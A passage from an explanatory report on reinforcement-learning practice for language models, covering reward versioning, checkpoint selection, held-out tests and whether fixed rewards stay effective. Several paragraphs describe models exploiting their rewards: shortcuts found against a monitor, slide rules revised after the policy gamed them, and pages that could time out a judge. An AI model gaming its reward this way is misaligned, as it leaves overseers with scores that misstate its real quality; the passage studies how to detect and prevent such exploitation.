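A drop in scores during SFT needs a different explanation, because SFT uses no reward. In CogEvol's larger model, SFT lowered scores on games by 17.9 points and on coding exercises by 7.0 compared with the untuned base. The training examples, which included few coding exercises, are the first thing to check. But these scores came from the old image-based judge, so the evaluation may also have been partly wrong.

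Bad data can also look like a broken reward. CogEvol's developers tried to reduce noise by taking all their slide prompts from a single source. The prompts were so uniform in style that the eight slides in each group got nearly the same score. Advantages shrank towards zero, and within 200 steps the model was worse than it had been after SFT. Bringing back prompts from several sources fixed the problem without changing the reward. In an earlier attempt, prompts that gave only a topic were too vague for the judge to score the content reliably, and more detailed prompts helped. Logging how much each reward term varies within groups would reveal near-identical scores early.

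Verma recommends examining each component of the reward and auditing the model's behavior when the reward rises but test results fall. In one of his runs, the reward climbed for 1,302 steps while accuracy fell.

### Versions of the reward

Once the company repairs its probe, scores from before and after the repair can't be compared directly. When CogEvol's developers made their judge stricter, all their page scores fell by about 25 points. They now rescore every earlier model whenever the reward changes. Under the current scoring, reinforcement learning raised the larger model's page score by 2.5 points, from 61.2 after SFT to 63.7. The SFT model had scored 73.2 under an early version of the scoring, and comparing that with 63.7 would make the gain look like a 9.5-point loss.

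The company should therefore number each version of the reward and keep the outputs and scores of every checkpoint it may want to compare. A version includes the judge model and its instructions, since replacing either can shift the scale, and the rule for what happens when a grader fails. CogEvol's system gives a page a neutral default score when a judge doesn't respond in time, which happened for fewer than 0.5% of pages, and marks the page so that the developers can exclude it. Without such a rule, a policy could benefit from writing pages that take too long to judge.

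### Stopping early without using up the tests

Saved checkpoints also let developers stop at the right point. In the Qwen team's run without a monitor, the share of clean solutions fell sharply late in training, while the overall pass rate could still rise. CogEvol's developers found that once a run of their larger model had leveled off, further training on new prompts of the same kind never produced a better model than the earlier checkpoint. For letters, developers could use the self-internalization gap to help choose when to stop, although it can't detect faults missing from the rubric. Early stopping can't preserve a quality that falls from the first update.

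Choosing the checkpoint with the highest test score biases that score upward. With 500 cases and a pass rate near 50%, a score has a standard error of about 2.2 points. If ten checkpoints are equally good and their errors are independent, the best score will be about 3.4 points too high on average. The company should retest the chosen checkpoint on new cases.

Turning a held-out measure into a reward has a similar drawback. After the trouble with benefit calculators, the company will want typed fields in its probe, and it should add them, because the quality matters and the model will otherwise lose it. But the repaired probe can't then independently test whether typed fields work. If the company adds every measure that reveals a problem to the reward, it will have no way to find out what the reward still misses.

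Developers can keep two groups of held-out measures, one for finding problems and choosing checkpoints during training, and the other for deciding whether to release the model. Whenever a measure becomes part of the reward, they replace it with one that works differently. Having advisers use the page by hand would be a better replacement than another automated probe that misses the same problems.

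CogEvol's results suggest how much an outside test can add. On its developers' own slide benchmark, the larger model tied for first with one of six general-purpose models and beat the other five. On PresentBench, a public test of slide decks with an average of 54 checklist questions per task, it scored 50.5, slightly behind three other general-purpose models at 51.8 to 53.5. The results don't contradict each other, because the rivals were different, but the outside test gives a more modest picture of the model.

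### Whether any fixed reward can last

*The Verification Horizon* concludes that no fixed reward stays effective as models become more capable, so developers must keep improving the reward along with the model. Part of its argument is that GRPO gets no training signal when every output in a group passes, which happens sooner with a stronger model. This saturation affects any pass-or-fail reward, but harder tasks can restore the signal without changing the reward.

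The Qwen team's other reason is that stronger models find new ways to exploit a reward. Its own experience supports this, since it kept finding new shortcuts and adding them to the monitor. CogEvol's rules for slides also went through five versions, each correcting something the policy had just learned to exploit. But the Qwen team didn't compare its updated monitor with an unchanged one, so its results don't show how much the updates contributed. Greater ability also doesn't always mean more exploitation, since larger models exploited the same reward less often in Yao and colleagues' experiments.

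The team also cites Rice's theorem, the result that no procedure can correctly answer a nontrivial question about program behavior for every possible program. The theorem matters little here because a trainer can withhold reward from any program it can't check. For some tasks, a fixed reward can also cover the whole goal. For example, a correct formal proof checker stays correct however capable the model is.

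The claim is more convincing for open-ended work such as the charity's letters, where no rubric covers everything that matters. A reward that matches advisers' judgments of today's letters may not match their judgments of a stronger model's letters. The company should repeat its stress tests and have advisers grade a new sample whenever it changes the base model, extends training well beyond earlier runs, or sees the reward rise while a held-out measure doesn't.
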